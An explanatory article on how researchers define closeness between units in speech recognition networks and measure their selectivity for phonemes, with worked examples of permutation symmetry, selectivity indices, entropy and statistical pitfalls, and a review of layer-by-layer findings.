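# Do Phoneme-Responsive Units Cluster Together in Speech Recognition Networks?

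## What does it mean for units in a speech recognition network to be close together?

A speech recognition network is an artificial neural network that converts recorded speech into text, or carries out one stage of that conversion. It consists of layers of units, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs one number, called its response. In a trained network, some units respond more to certain phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words in a language, than to others. Neuroscientists who find brain cells that respond this way can ask where in the brain they are, but units in a network have no natural positions. Researchers must therefore define the distance between two units before they can answer whether phoneme-responsive units cluster together.

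### From a sound wave to phoneme scores

The English words "bat" and "pat" differ in one phoneme, /b/ versus /p/. Different phonemes can share phonetic features. Both /b/ and /p/ are stops, meaning that the speaker blocks the airflow completely and then releases it (the manner of articulation), and both are made with the two lips (the place of articulation). They differ only in voicing, because the vocal folds vibrate for /b/ but not for /p/. The phoneme /d/ has the same voicing and manner as /b/, but the speaker blocks the air at the ridge behind the upper teeth. The phoneme /m/ is also voiced and made with the lips, but air escapes through the nose. A unit that responds to /b/, /d/ and /g/ may therefore be responding to the features that voiced stops share, rather than to any one of the three phonemes in particular.

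The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) analyses a telephone recording of a woman saying "she just had a baby". The word "she" lasts 0.257 seconds and contains two phonemes, written /sh/ and /iy/ in the textbook's plain-letter notation. Telephone speech is recorded as 8,000 air pressure measurements per second, so the word's waveform is a list of a little over 2,000 numbers. The /sh/ part looks like irregular noise, while the /iy/ part repeats regularly, once for each opening of the vocal folds.

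Many recognisers first cut the waveform into frames. A typical frame covers 25 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so 24 complete frames fit into "she". For each frame, a bank of filters measures the energy in, for example, 80 frequency bands, which are narrower at low frequencies, where human hearing is more sensitive. This turns the word into a grid of 24 frames by 80 numbers. In this recording, the vowel has energy peaks at about 540 and 2,581 hertz, and the positions of such peaks are a major cue for distinguishing vowels.

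An alignment attaches a phoneme label to each frame. Suppose /sh/ changes to /iy/ at 120 milliseconds. If each frame is labeled by the sound at its midpoint, the first 11 frames are labeled /sh/ and the other 13 /iy/, although two frames near the boundary contain both sounds. For TIMIT, a widely used corpus of 6,300 sentences read by 630 speakers, software placed the boundaries and people corrected them. TIMIT's labels are finer than phonemes. For example, the "t" in "water" has its own symbol when the speaker only taps the tongue, so getting phonemes from TIMIT requires merging some of its categories.

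The acoustic model is the part of the recogniser that maps short stretches of sound, called frames, to scores for speech sounds. When it is a neural network, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One common choice is the rectified linear function (ReLU), which replaces negative totals with zero. The last layer has one output per phoneme. For a frame from the middle of /sh/, a good acoustic model gives /sh/ a high score, the similar sound /s/ a lower one, and /iy/ a very low one. The question of clustering is about the units in the hidden layers between the input and the output, which are not assigned to particular phonemes.

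Not every recogniser has phonemes at its output. In a hybrid recogniser, the network supplies phonetic probabilities to a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how sounds follow one another. Hybrid systems had overtaken the older, purely statistical ones by 2012 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) describes conventional systems, in which engineers train an acoustic model, a pronunciation model and a language model separately. The acoustic model is trained to predict phones in context, which are variants of a sound that depend on its neighbours.

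End-to-end recognisers replace this chain with one network that goes from sound to letters or pieces of words. One example is OpenAI's Whisper, whose second version was trained on 680,000 hours of speech. These networks are not given phoneme labels, so any units that respond selectively to particular phonemes develop without them. Researchers still need an alignment from another source, because most end-to-end systems lack accurate timing information, as *A Comparison of Hybrid and End-to-End Models for Syllable Recognition* (2019) pointed out.

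Self-supervised speech models, such as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, first learn to predict hidden stretches of audio in recordings without transcripts. Engineers can then adapt them to speech recognition with a smaller set of transcribed recordings. HuBERT produces one list of responses every 20 milliseconds, or about a dozen for the word "she", so researchers must reduce phoneme labels given every 10 milliseconds to one every 20 milliseconds before matching them to its units.

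### Why the order of units carries no information

Software stores the units of a layer in a numbered list, and it is tempting to treat units 17 and 18 as neighbours. The arithmetic of the network rules this out. For a hidden layer of three units, the contribution to the next layer is

a₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·σ(w₂·x + b₂) + a₃·σ(w₃·x + b₃)

where x is the input, w the incoming weights of a unit, b its bias, σ the nonlinear function and a its outgoing weights. This is a sum with one term per unit, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

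In a toy example, a layer with ReLU units and no biases takes the pair (2, 1) as input and outputs scores for /sh/ and /iy/.

| Unit | Incoming weights | Response | Weight to /sh/ | Weight to /iy/ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The score for /sh/ is 3×1 + 1×3 + 0×0 = 6, and the score for /iy/ is 3×1 + 1×0 + 0×4 = 3. If B and C swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the list of responses changes from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 0, 1), but the scores are still 3×1 + 0×0 + 1×3 = 6 and 3×1 + 0×4 + 1×0 = 3. If the outgoing weights don't move with the units, the scores become 3 and 7, and the network picks the wrong phoneme.

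Three units allow six orderings, and a layer of n units allows n! (n factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). For 256 units, that number has 507 digits. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general rule for any permutation of a hidden layer. In a plain stack of layers, each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the factorials multiply. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) treats unordered inputs and outputs as a separate and stronger assumption. That assumption fails for speech because the first frequency band is the lowest one and the output for /sh/ has to remain the output for /sh/.

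Training does not single out an order either. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) notes that in fully connected networks, exchanging two units of the same hidden layer leaves the training objective unchanged. The usual random starting weights do not depend on a unit's number either, so unit 17 in one network has no special relation to unit 17 in another network with the same design. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) needed algorithms to reorder one network's units to match another's before merging the two, in experiments that included image classifiers. The transformer layers that make up most of Whisper and HuBERT add their results to a list of numbers that all layers share, so any reordering of that list must be the same in every layer. This leaves fewer equivalent orderings, but none of them is privileged.

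Units are numbered in an arbitrary order, so a run of /sh/-preferring units at numbers 40 to 48 is no evidence of grouping. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, Krug and Stober (2019) gave this arbitrary order as the reason they could not interpret plots of a speech recogniser's deeper layers by eye.

Convolutional layers contain an exception. Each small filter in such a layer slides along the frames and produces a feature map, a series of responses with one value per position in time. These values have a real order because the frames do. If the filters also slide across frequency, the map has a second ordered axis, from low to high. The filters themselves remain interchangeable, and *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) and *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) both extend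 the permutation argument to them. In Whisper the filters slide only along time, and each one sums over all the frequency bands, so even the order of the bands is lost after the first layer. If each filter counts as one unit, a patch of strong responses in a feature map shows when a sound occurred or at what frequency its energy lay, not a cluster of units.

### Four senses of closeness

With the numbering out of play, researchers can still call two units close in four senses, and these can disagree about the same pair.

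Two units can be close together in the sense that they have similar selectivity profiles. A unit's selectivity profile is the list of its responses to every phoneme. Suppose three units respond to /b/, /d/, /s/ and /sh/ with (5, 4, 1, 0), (15, 12, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 4, 5). The first two respond in the same proportions, mostly to stops, and the third responds mostly to fricatives, the hissing sounds. Cosine similarity, which compares proportions and ignores size, is 1 for the first and second units and 0.19 for the first and third. Straight-line distance puts the first unit closer to the third (8.2) than to the second (13.0), because the second responds three times as strongly as the first. The size of a response means little in a ReLU network, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by three and dividing its outgoing weights by three doesn't change the function the network computes.

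A positive finding in this sense would show that the layer contains groups of units with very similar preferences. It would not show where those units are located or that the network relies on the groups. The units might also be similar for reasons unrelated to speech, since *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* derives a tendency for interchangeable units to become identical copies of each other, whatever the task.

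Two units can be considered close if a strong connection joins them or if their connection weights are similar. Units in the same feedforward layer aren't connected to one another, though units in recurrent layers are, so a strong connection usually joins units in different layers. Units within a layer can be compared by their incoming or outgoing weights. Those with nearly the same incoming weights and biases respond similarly to every input, whether or not it is a phoneme. Those with the same outgoing weights have the same effect on the next layer when they respond equally strongly, but they may respond to quite different sounds. A positive finding would show that a set of units is grouped by its connections, but only recorded responses can show whether the group has anything to do with phonemes.

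Raw connection strength is also a poor measure, for the same reason as raw response size. Unit B in the toy layer has a weight of 3 to /sh/. If we double B's incoming weights and halve that outgoing weight, B contributes 2 × 1.5 to the /sh/ score instead of 1 × 3. The connection is now half as strong, but the score is unchanged.

Units can be close together in a layout that software computes after training, usually by placing units with similar responses near each other on a flat map. Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) compared 11 ways of doing this in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, though they used image classifiers, not speech networks. A patch of /sh/-preferring units on a map made this way reflects similarity between their responses, but it isn't further evidence of grouping because the method used that similarity to position them.

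**Nearby positions in a trained layout.** The designer fixes each unit's position before training, for instance on a square grid, and adds a term to the loss (the quantity that training reduces) that makes neighbouring units similar. Swapping two distant units still leaves the phoneme scores unchanged, but it generally changes the added term, so the units' positions are not arbitrary. Patches of phoneme-selective units on the grid would therefore be a property of the trained network, and would show that pressure towards similar neighbours is enough to group these units. They would not show that a recogniser trained without that pressure groups its units in a comparable way. Even with the pressure, patches may not form. When Krug and Stober made the weights of neighbouring filters similar, responses to individual phonemes stayed spread over many parts of the grid.

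### Clusters of units and clusters of sounds

Speech researchers also use "cluster" to mean a group of similar sounds. Both kinds of cluster can come from the same table of responses, with a row for each phoneme and a column for each unit. Comparing columns identifies units with similar preferences, while comparing rows identifies phonemes that produce similar responses across the layer. One kind of cluster can exist without the other, as an example with six invented units shows.

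| Phoneme | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /b/ | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| /d/ | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| /s/ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| /sh/ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The phonemes fall into two perfectly tight groups, stops and fricatives, but the units form an even gradation from stop-preferring to fricative-preferring, with no gap that would separate them into groups. Swapping the rows and columns gives two tight groups of units and an even gradation of sounds. A plot in which each dot is a frame can therefore show a separate cluster for each phoneme whether or not the units cluster.

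The terms used to describe HuBERT can cause this confusion. Training begins by sorting short stretches of audio (172 million in the original version) into 100 clusters by their acoustic measurements, and Jurafsky and Martin call each cluster an "acoustic unit". A later stage sorts the responses of an intermediate layer into 500 clusters. In both stages, the members of a cluster are moments of sound, not elements of the network. The first 100 clusters exist before the network itself is trained, so they cannot be evidence of how its units group.

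## How is a unit's response to phonemes measured?

To measure a unit's selectivity, researchers play recordings to a trained network, store the unit's response at every frame, and use an alignment to look up which phoneme the speaker was producing at that frame. This gives hundreds or thousands of responses to each phoneme. A selectivity measure reduces them to one number per phoneme, or to a single number for the whole unit. Measures differ in what they count as a preference, and some make a unit look selective even when it responds to everything alike.

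Researchers must also decide over what period to measure a unit's response to a phoneme. *A tale of two lexica*, a study of networks that map speech to words, used the 100 milliseconds after the phoneme begins. *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* used the largest absolute response during the phoneme. With this second measure, a long vowel has more frames in which to reach a high value than a short /p/, and a strongly negative response counts as much as a strongly positive one.

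### Counting the phonemes that a unit tells apart

The phoneme selectivity index comes from neuroscience. Mesgarani, Cheung and colleagues (2014), in *Phonetic Feature Encoding in Human Superior Temporal Gyrus*, recorded from electrodes on the brains of six epilepsy patients while they listened to 500 sentences spoken by 400 people. Most of the electrodes that responded to speech lay over the superior temporal gyrus, a part of the cortex involved in processing speech sounds. For each electrode, the researchers took the response in a 50-millisecond window centred 150 milliseconds after the start of each phoneme. They then compared the responses to 33 English phonemes, two phonemes at a time:

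PSI(p) = the number of other phonemes q for which the responses to p and q differ at P < 0.01

The index for one phoneme runs from 0 (the electrode doesn't distinguish it from any other) to 32 (the electrode distinguishes it from all the others). The 33 values, one for each phoneme, form the electrode's selectivity profile.

The comparison is a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the responses to both phonemes together and checks whether those to one phoneme rank higher than expected by chance. The result depends heavily on the number of examples. With four examples of each phoneme, even a perfect separation has a 2 in 70 (0.029) probability of arising by chance, which is above the 0.01 limit. With five of each, the probability is 2 in 252 (0.008), which is below it. A phoneme can therefore score low just because it is rare. With many examples, even a difference too small to matter can produce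 a high score.

The index also ignores whether a unit responds more or less to a phoneme than to the others. A unit that responds only to /p/ gets 32 for /p/, and so does a unit that responds to every phoneme except /p/. The sparse coding study avoided this by counting only the phonemes with a lower median response than the one being scored.

Another problem is that some differences will be significant by chance. Thirty-three phonemes form 528 pairs, so a unit with no preferences will show about five significant differences at the 0.01 level, and a layer of 256 such units will show about 1,350. *The auditory representation of speech sounds in human motor cortex* used the same index but corrected its tests for multiple comparisons.

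Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015), in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, applied the index, previously used on brain recordings, to an acoustic model trained to recognise phonemes. Mesgarani's lecture slides, *Reverse-engineering the cortical processing of speech*, give the details. The network had five hidden layers of 256 sigmoid units, whose responses lie between 0 and 1, and its input at each step covered 11 frames. The team considered a unit selective for a phoneme if its index for that phoneme was at least 25. One of the units selective for /t/ also responded to the hissing sound that often came just before /t/, so a window that starts too early would count part of the response to /s/ as a response to /t/.

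### Dividing a unit's activity among the phonemes

Sim (2016), in *Sensitivity-Characterised Activity Neurogram (SCAN) for Visualising and Understanding the Inner Workings*, asked what share of a unit's total activity falls on each phoneme. He studied an acoustic model with seven hidden layers of 2,048 sigmoid units, and used 40 labels: 39 phonemes and silence. For a unit with response h(t) at frame t, the sensitivity to label s is

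a(s) = Σₜ γₛ(t)·h(t) / Σₛ Σₜ γₛ(t)·h(t)

where γₛ(t) is 1 if the alignment gives frame t the label s, and 0 otherwise. The numerator adds up the unit's responses during s, and the denominator adds up its responses during everything. The shares are never negative and sum to 1, provided that the responses aren't negative either. For units that can give negative responses, researchers have to rescale first.

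To get one number per unit, Sim calculated the normalised entropy of the shares:

E = −Σₛ a(s)·log a(s) / log S

where S is the number of labels. E is 0 if all the activity falls on one label and 1 if every label gets an equal share, so low values mean high selectivity.

A unit with constant activation shows a weakness in the formula. Suppose the unit's response is 0.5 at every frame, and the recordings contain 600 frames of silence, 300 of /aa/ and 100 of /p/.

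| | Silence | /aa/ | /p/ | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 600 | 300 | 100 | |
| Sum of responses | 300 | 150 | 50 | |
| Share of the sum | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Average response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Share of the averages | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The sums make the unit look six times as sensitive to silence as to /p/, although it responds identically to both, because the recordings contain more silence than /p/. Averaging the responses within each phoneme before calculating the shares removes this effect and gives the correct entropy of 1.

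It isn't clear whether Sim made this correction. His formula sums over frames, and he mentions no adjustment. Silence had more training frames than the other labels and by far the highest sensitivity. An uncorrected calculation would produce this, but so would a real preference for silence. However, his entropy plot shows many units at a value of 1, especially from the third layer onwards. Under the printed formula, a unit reaches 1 only if its average response to each label is inversely proportional to the number of frames with that label. In the example above, its average responses to silence, /aa/ and /p/ would have to be in the ratio 1 to 2 to 6. Many units are unlikely to do this by chance, so Sim probably either corrected for frame counts or gave equal shares to units that hardly responded. He also describes the plot as showing 1,024 units per layer, half the number in the network he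 says he analysed, which adds to the doubt.

In the master's thesis *Activity of Neural Network in Hidden Layers*, Fábry (2016) rebuilt Sim's method for networks trained on recordings of meetings and ran into the frame-count problem. Almost 25% of the frames were silence, while the other 42 labels averaged less than 1.8% each. With those proportions, a unit with constant output would have an entropy of about 0.89. When Fábry assigned units to labels on Sim's two-dimensional map, more than 90% of the units went to silence and a few frequent phonemes.

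Fábry tried two remedies. The first, adjusting for how often each label occurred, cut the silence region in one layer from 382 units to 12 and raised the region of the rare phoneme /zh/ (the middle consonant of "vision") from 1 unit to 100. The equation in the thesis multiplies each sum by the label's share of the frames, which would make the imbalance worse. Dividing by that share would produce the effect Fábry describes. The second remedy, shortening every silence to at most 15 frames, reduced the silence region to 127 units, but it mostly benefited another common label, the vowel /ah/, whose region grew from 135 units to 344.

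Even with the right averages, entropy does not identify a unit's preferred phonemes. With 40 labels, a unit that responds equally to the six English stops and to nothing else has an entropy of 0.49, as does one that responds only to any other six phonemes equally, however unrelated. Entropy also depends on the unit's resting level. A unit with average responses of 0.1, 0 and 0 to three phonemes has an entropy of 0, while one with averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 has an entropy above 0.99, although the response to the preferred phoneme is higher by 0.1 in both. The next layer's biases could cancel the constant 0.8, so the two units may be equally useful to the network.

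### Comparing a unit with its own average

Activation profiles subtract a unit's resting level from its responses. *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (Krug, Knaebel and Stober, 2018) introduced a version that ignores timing. It sorts each unit's responses by value, so a unit that responds 0, 1, 3 over three moments has the same profile as one that responds 3, 1, 0.

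The later form keeps the timing and accounts for the unit's influence on the output. Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, applied it to an 11-layer convolutional network that predicts letters. The network's training recordings had no phoneme labels, so the researchers used a second model, trained on a pronunciation dictionary, to convert spellings into phonemes. The labels therefore reflect the pronunciation expected from a dictionary, which may differ from what a speaker said.

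To build the profile of a phoneme such as /t/, the software first calculates the gradient of the predicted letter's score with respect to each unit's response, which is how much the score would change if the response changed slightly. For each example of /t/ and each layer, it finds the moment when the response multiplied by the absolute gradient is largest, and crops the example so that this moment is in the centre. This works like the averaging of brain recordings around a stimulus, except that the moment of greatest influence replaces the start of the stimulus. The software then combines the centred examples:

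profile = (average response to /t/ − average response to all the data) × gradient mask

The mask is the average gradient for /t/, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It shrinks responses that have little effect on the prediction. Krug and Stober turn the resulting series of values into one number per unit:

r = sign(sum of the values) × sum of the absolute values

Suppose a unit's response differs from its overall average by +0.1, +0.6 and −0.2 at three moments, and the mask is 0, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each difference by its mask value gives a profile of 0, 0.6 and −0.1. The profile's sum is positive and its absolute values add up to 0.7, so r is +0.7.

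A small difference in profile values can reverse the sign of the score this formula gives. A unit with profile values of 0.5 and −0.4 scores +0.9, while one with 0.4 and −0.5 scores −0.9, although the two differ by only 0.1 at each moment. For the experiment with filters on a grid, Krug and Stober instead plotted the average over time. This gives the two units nearly identical values of 0.05 and −0.05, but averages so close to zero hide the units' response to the phoneme.

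The mask also complicates a search for clusters. A low value after masking can mean that the unit doesn't respond to /t/, or that it responds strongly but has little effect on the predicted letter. Researchers would also need the profiles from before masking to find out whether units with similar responses are close together.

### Effect sizes and significance tests

A researcher can also compare a unit's responses to one phoneme with its responses to all the others. The usual measure of the size of the difference is d-prime:

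d′ = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two average responses and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations. Suppose a unit averages 0.52 for /p/ and 0.50 for other phonemes, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both cases. Its d′ is 0.2. If the responses follow bell curves, a randomly chosen example of /p/ produces a higher response than a randomly chosen example of another phoneme about 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

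A t-test measures how confident one can be that the difference isn't zero. With n examples in each group, t is d′ × √(n/2). For this unit, 100 examples of each give a t of 1.4, which isn't significant, while 10,000 of each give 14, even though the unit's preference is equally weak in both cases. The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent, but neighbouring frames share part of the same audio and usually belong to the same sound. Using one value per spoken phoneme is safer than using one per frame, though phonemes from the same speaker are still related.

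A recent study shows how far d′ and t can diverge. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) examined a model with a trained layout that handles images, sound and text. They compared speech with other sounds and did not test phonemes. A group of 340 units responded less to "quilted" speech, in which processing destroys the speech but preserves its basic acoustic properties, than to the other conditions (d′ = −0.19, t = −40.5). Another group of 622 units preferred written sentences to lists of non-words (d′ = 1.39, t = 28.1). The sentence effect is about seven times as large as the speech effect by d′, but the speech effect is larger in magnitude by t.

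The t-test in that study treated each of the 340 units as a separate observation, so its large value (t = −40.5) means that the same small difference appeared consistently across units. But training had pushed neighbouring units in this model to respond alike, so the units are not independent, and the t-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Testing many units requires a correction for false positives. With 2,048 units and 40 phonemes, a study that tests every pair runs 81,920 tests, and about 819 would pass at the 0.01 level even if no unit had any preference. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00000012. This makes even one false positive unlikely, though it also misses many real but weak preferences. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected proportion of false positives among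 the tests that pass. Neither correction measures how strong a preference is, so a study that reports corrected t-tests should also report d′.

### Mutual information and average precision

Mutual information measures how much a unit's response reveals about which phoneme is being spoken:

I = Σ p(h, s) · log₂ [ p(h, s) / (p(h)·p(s)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of response level h and phoneme s, and the result is in bits. If the response is independent of the phoneme, the two probabilities in the fraction are equal and the information is 0. The measure can detect complicated patterns that a difference in averages might miss, such as medium responses to /s/ but either very high or very low responses to everything else. To compute the sum, researchers must sort continuous responses into bins, and with few frames per bin the estimate is above zero even for a unit that carries no information.

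Average precision measures how well a unit detects one phoneme, such as /p/. The researcher ranks all frames from the highest response to the lowest, calculates the fraction of frames that are /p/ up to and including each /p/ frame, and averages these fractions. If the only /p/ frames rank first and third, the fractions are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking scores about the phoneme's share of the data, which is 0.1 for /p/ and 0.6 for silence in the example above, so a score of 0.6 would be strong for /p/ but no better than chance for silence.

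Four artificial units, tested on the same 1,000 frames, show how the measures differ. Each unit's response is either 1 or 0, and silence counts as a third phoneme. Where a cell has three values, they are for silence, /aa/ and /p/.

| Unit responds to | Selectivity index | Entropy (sums) | Entropy (averages) | Response minus overall average | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0, 0, 0 | 0.82 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
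| Only /p/ | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Only silence | 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4, −0.6, −0.6 | 0.97 |
| Everything except /p/ | 1, 1, 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.9 | 0.47 |

The selectivity index and mutual information don't distinguish the unit that responds only to /p/ from the one that responds to everything except /p/. Entropy does, but it rates the unit that responds equally to silence and /aa/ as more selective when activity is summed over frames than when it is averaged. Silence has twice as many frames as /aa/, so it accounts for two thirds of the summed activity but only half of the averaged activity. Mutual information gives the perfect silence detector twice the score of the perfect /p/ detector, because silence is more common and detecting it removes more uncertainty.

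Subtracting the overall average also makes a unit's profile depend on how many frames each phoneme has. The silence detector has an overall average of 0.6, since 60% of the frames are silence. Its profile is therefore 0.4 for silence and −0.6 for /aa/ and /p/. Judged by absolute value, the detector appears to respond most strongly to /aa/ and /p/, which it does not respond to at all. Subtracting the average of the three phoneme averages instead gives a baseline of 1/3, and the profile becomes 0.67 for silence and −0.33 for /aa/ and /p/.

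### Why the threshold matters

All of these measures produce a range of values, so the number of "phoneme-responsive" units depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. Nagamine and colleagues used an index of at least 25. Krug and Stober picked the five units with the largest absolute r for each phoneme, and AlKhamissi and colleagues used the top 1% of units for a group that preferred images of objects. A fixed score can select anywhere from no units to nearly all of them, while a fixed number or percentage always selects the same quantity, even from an untrained network with random weights. The top 1% of a 2,048-unit layer is 20 units, even if those units are only slightly more selective than the rest.

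A unit's score also depends on which responses the study compares. Mesgarani and colleagues first selected electrodes that responded differently to speech and to silence, which left 37 to 102 per participant. A unit could pass such a test by responding equally to all speech, without being selective for any phoneme. A study should therefore state its comparison, measure and cut-off, as well as how many units pass when the phoneme labels are shuffled, which shows how many to expect by chance.

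The cut-off for counting a unit as responsive can determine whether responsive units appear to cluster. If it is so low that 90% of the units in a layer count as responsive to /s/, almost any two neighbours will share the label. If it is so high that only three units pass, there are too few to form a pattern. Repeating the analysis at several cut-offs shows whether a cluster depends on a particular choice.

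### One phoneme or a phonetic feature?

A unit can score high for /p/ without being selective for /p/ in particular. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to the six stops /p/, /t/, /k/, /b/, /d/ and /g/, and equally weakly to the other 27 of the 33 phonemes on Mesgarani's list. Its index is 27 for each stop, so with a cut-off of 25 it would count as selective for all six. On this list, that cut-off admits units that respond equally to as many as eight phonemes. Only an index of 32 means that the unit's response to /p/ differs from its response to every other phoneme.

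In the slides on Nagamine's network, one unit responds to the eight English sounds that begin with a complete closure of the mouth (the six stops and the first sounds of "chip" and "jump"). Another responds only to the four voiceless sounds in that set. A third responds to /p/, /b/, /m/, /f/ and /v/, which all involve the lips but differ in manner of articulation. All three units respond to /p/, so a map that labels units by whether they respond to /p/ would group them together. A map that labels them by phonetic feature would separate them, because the first represents manner, the second manner combined with voicing, and the third place.

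Researchers can distinguish selectivity for a phoneme from selectivity for a phonetic feature by comparing phonemes that differ in a single feature. A unit selective for /p/ should respond more to /p/ than to /b/, which differs in voicing, or to /t/ and /k/, which differ in place of articulation. A unit that responds similarly to all the stops is better described as selective for manner of articulation.

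A unit that responds to only one phoneme can also be mistaken for one that is selective for a phonetic feature. Mesgarani and colleagues recalculated their index for 14 phonetic features by pooling the responses to all phonemes that share a feature. Suppose a unit responds 1 to /b/ and 0 to everything else. Its average over the six stops is 0.17, against 0 for the other phonemes, so it appears selective for stops. It also appears selective for voiced sounds and sounds made with the lips, for the same reason. To claim that a unit is selective for a feature, researchers therefore need to measure its response to each phoneme separately and show that most phonemes with that feature raise the response.

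## Which layers contain phoneme-selective units, and does the network need them?

Units that respond more to some phonemes than to others appear as early as the first hidden layer, and training on phoneme labels makes this selectivity clearer in deeper layers. Many of these units respond to a phonetic feature shared by several phonemes rather than to a single phoneme. A unit can be highly selective and still have almost no effect on the output, so researchers have to remove units and measure how the output changes to find out whether the network needs them.

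### Selectivity from the first layer onwards

In 2015, Nagamine and colleagues found units selective for particular manners and places of articulation in every hidden layer of their acoustic model. Such units are to be expected even in the first layer, where each unit adds up weighted energy values from 11 frames. A unit with positive weights for high frequencies and negative weights for low ones will respond more to /s/ and /z/ than to vowels. The preferences became more explicit in deeper layers, where units combine the responses of many earlier units.

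Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2016) found the same result in *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, where they trained a network of the same size on TIMIT's 4,620 training sentences. They used the F-ratio, which divides the variation in responses between phonemes by the variation among examples of the same phoneme. In deeper layers, the responses depended more on the phoneme and less on the speaker's sex. A classifier that used a whole layer's responses also identified phonemes better with depth, by up to 11%. The test covered only audio where at least 10 of 11 frames belonged to one phoneme, which favours long vowels and fricatives over short stops.

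However, Räsänen and colleagues found fewer highly informative units in the deeper layers than in the earlier ones when they calculated the mutual information between each unit's response and the phoneme. They concluded that deep layers spread the information across units, with each unit contributing to several phonemes.

Narrower preferences would also lower the mutual information. With 39 equally common phonemes, a unit that switches on for 19 of them and off for the other 20 carries almost 1 bit. A unit that switches on only for /p/ carries just 0.17 bits, because it is usually off, and being off rules out only one phoneme. A layer whose units narrowed from broad classes to single phonemes would therefore show the same decline. The average mutual information can't distinguish the two explanations, though the units' selectivity profiles could.

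### Different units for different versions of a sound

Two units can prefer the same phoneme and still respond to different examples of it. Nagamine and colleagues grouped examples of /t/ by how strongly each activated the /t/-selective units. In the first hidden layer, most examples in one group came after a hissing sound, as in "stop", while those in another group did not.

The slides by Mesgarani compare three of these units. The one that also responded to the hiss before the /t/ responds most strongly to consonants made at the ridge behind the upper teeth. The other two responded only to the /t/ itself. One of them responds most strongly to stops with a lot of high-frequency energy, and the other to /t/, /sh/-like sounds, and the first sounds of "chip" and "jump". All three units passed the team's threshold for /t/, but none is selective for /t/ alone.

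Whether two units cluster together can depend on how similarity is measured. Suppose 100 of 1,000 frames are /t/. One unit responds with 1 to the 50 /t/ frames that follow /s/ and with 0 to everything else, and another does the same for the remaining 50. Both have a mean response of 0.5 to /t/ and 0 to every other phoneme, so a method that compares these selectivity profiles will group them together. But the units are never active at the same time, and their responses across the 1,000 frames have a correlation of about −0.05, so a method that compares responses frame by frame will treat them as unrelated.

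The deeper layers seem to work mainly on the difficult examples. *On the Role of Nonlinear Transformations in Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models* (Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani, 2016) found that the part of each layer's response that a linear formula could not predict grew with depth. The early layers already separated examples that were easy to tell apart, while the later layers mostly separated ones that sounded alike, such as examples of /p/, /t/ and /k/ that overlapped in the first layer. A follow-up, *Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Nagamine and Mesgarani, 2017), expressed the network's entire calculation for each input as a linear transform and found that the network had formed prototypical transforms to cover the variation within each phoneme class. This fits the finding that different units handle different versions of /t/.

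### Vowels early, silence late

In his 2016 study, Sim trained a network with seven hidden layers on 15 hours of speech, some of it clean and some with one of six kinds of noise. To compare the layers phoneme by phoneme, he averaged each label's share of activity over all the units in a layer, then followed that average through the seven layers. The 40 labels fell into four groups.

| Average share of activity in deeper layers | Labels |
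|---|---|
| Rises steeply | Silence |
| Stays about level | /p/, /b/, /k/, /f/, /v/, /th/, /m/, /n/, /ng/ |
| Falls | /t/, /d/, /g/, /s/, /z/, /dh/, /hh/, /w/, /r/ and six vowels |
| Falls steeply | /l/, /y/, /ch/, /jh/, /sh/, /zh/ and nine vowels |

Sim concluded that the network learns to classify vowels first, then stop consonants, fricatives and nasals, and finally silence. His explanation was that vowels have a stable structure that survives noise, while "silence" in these recordings is hard to recognise because it includes many kinds of background noise.

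His grouping only partly supports this order. Activity falls with depth for all 15 vowels and stays level for all three nasals. But among the stops, it falls for /t/, /d/ and /g/ and stays level for /p/, /b/ and /k/, and it stays level for only three of the nine fricatives.

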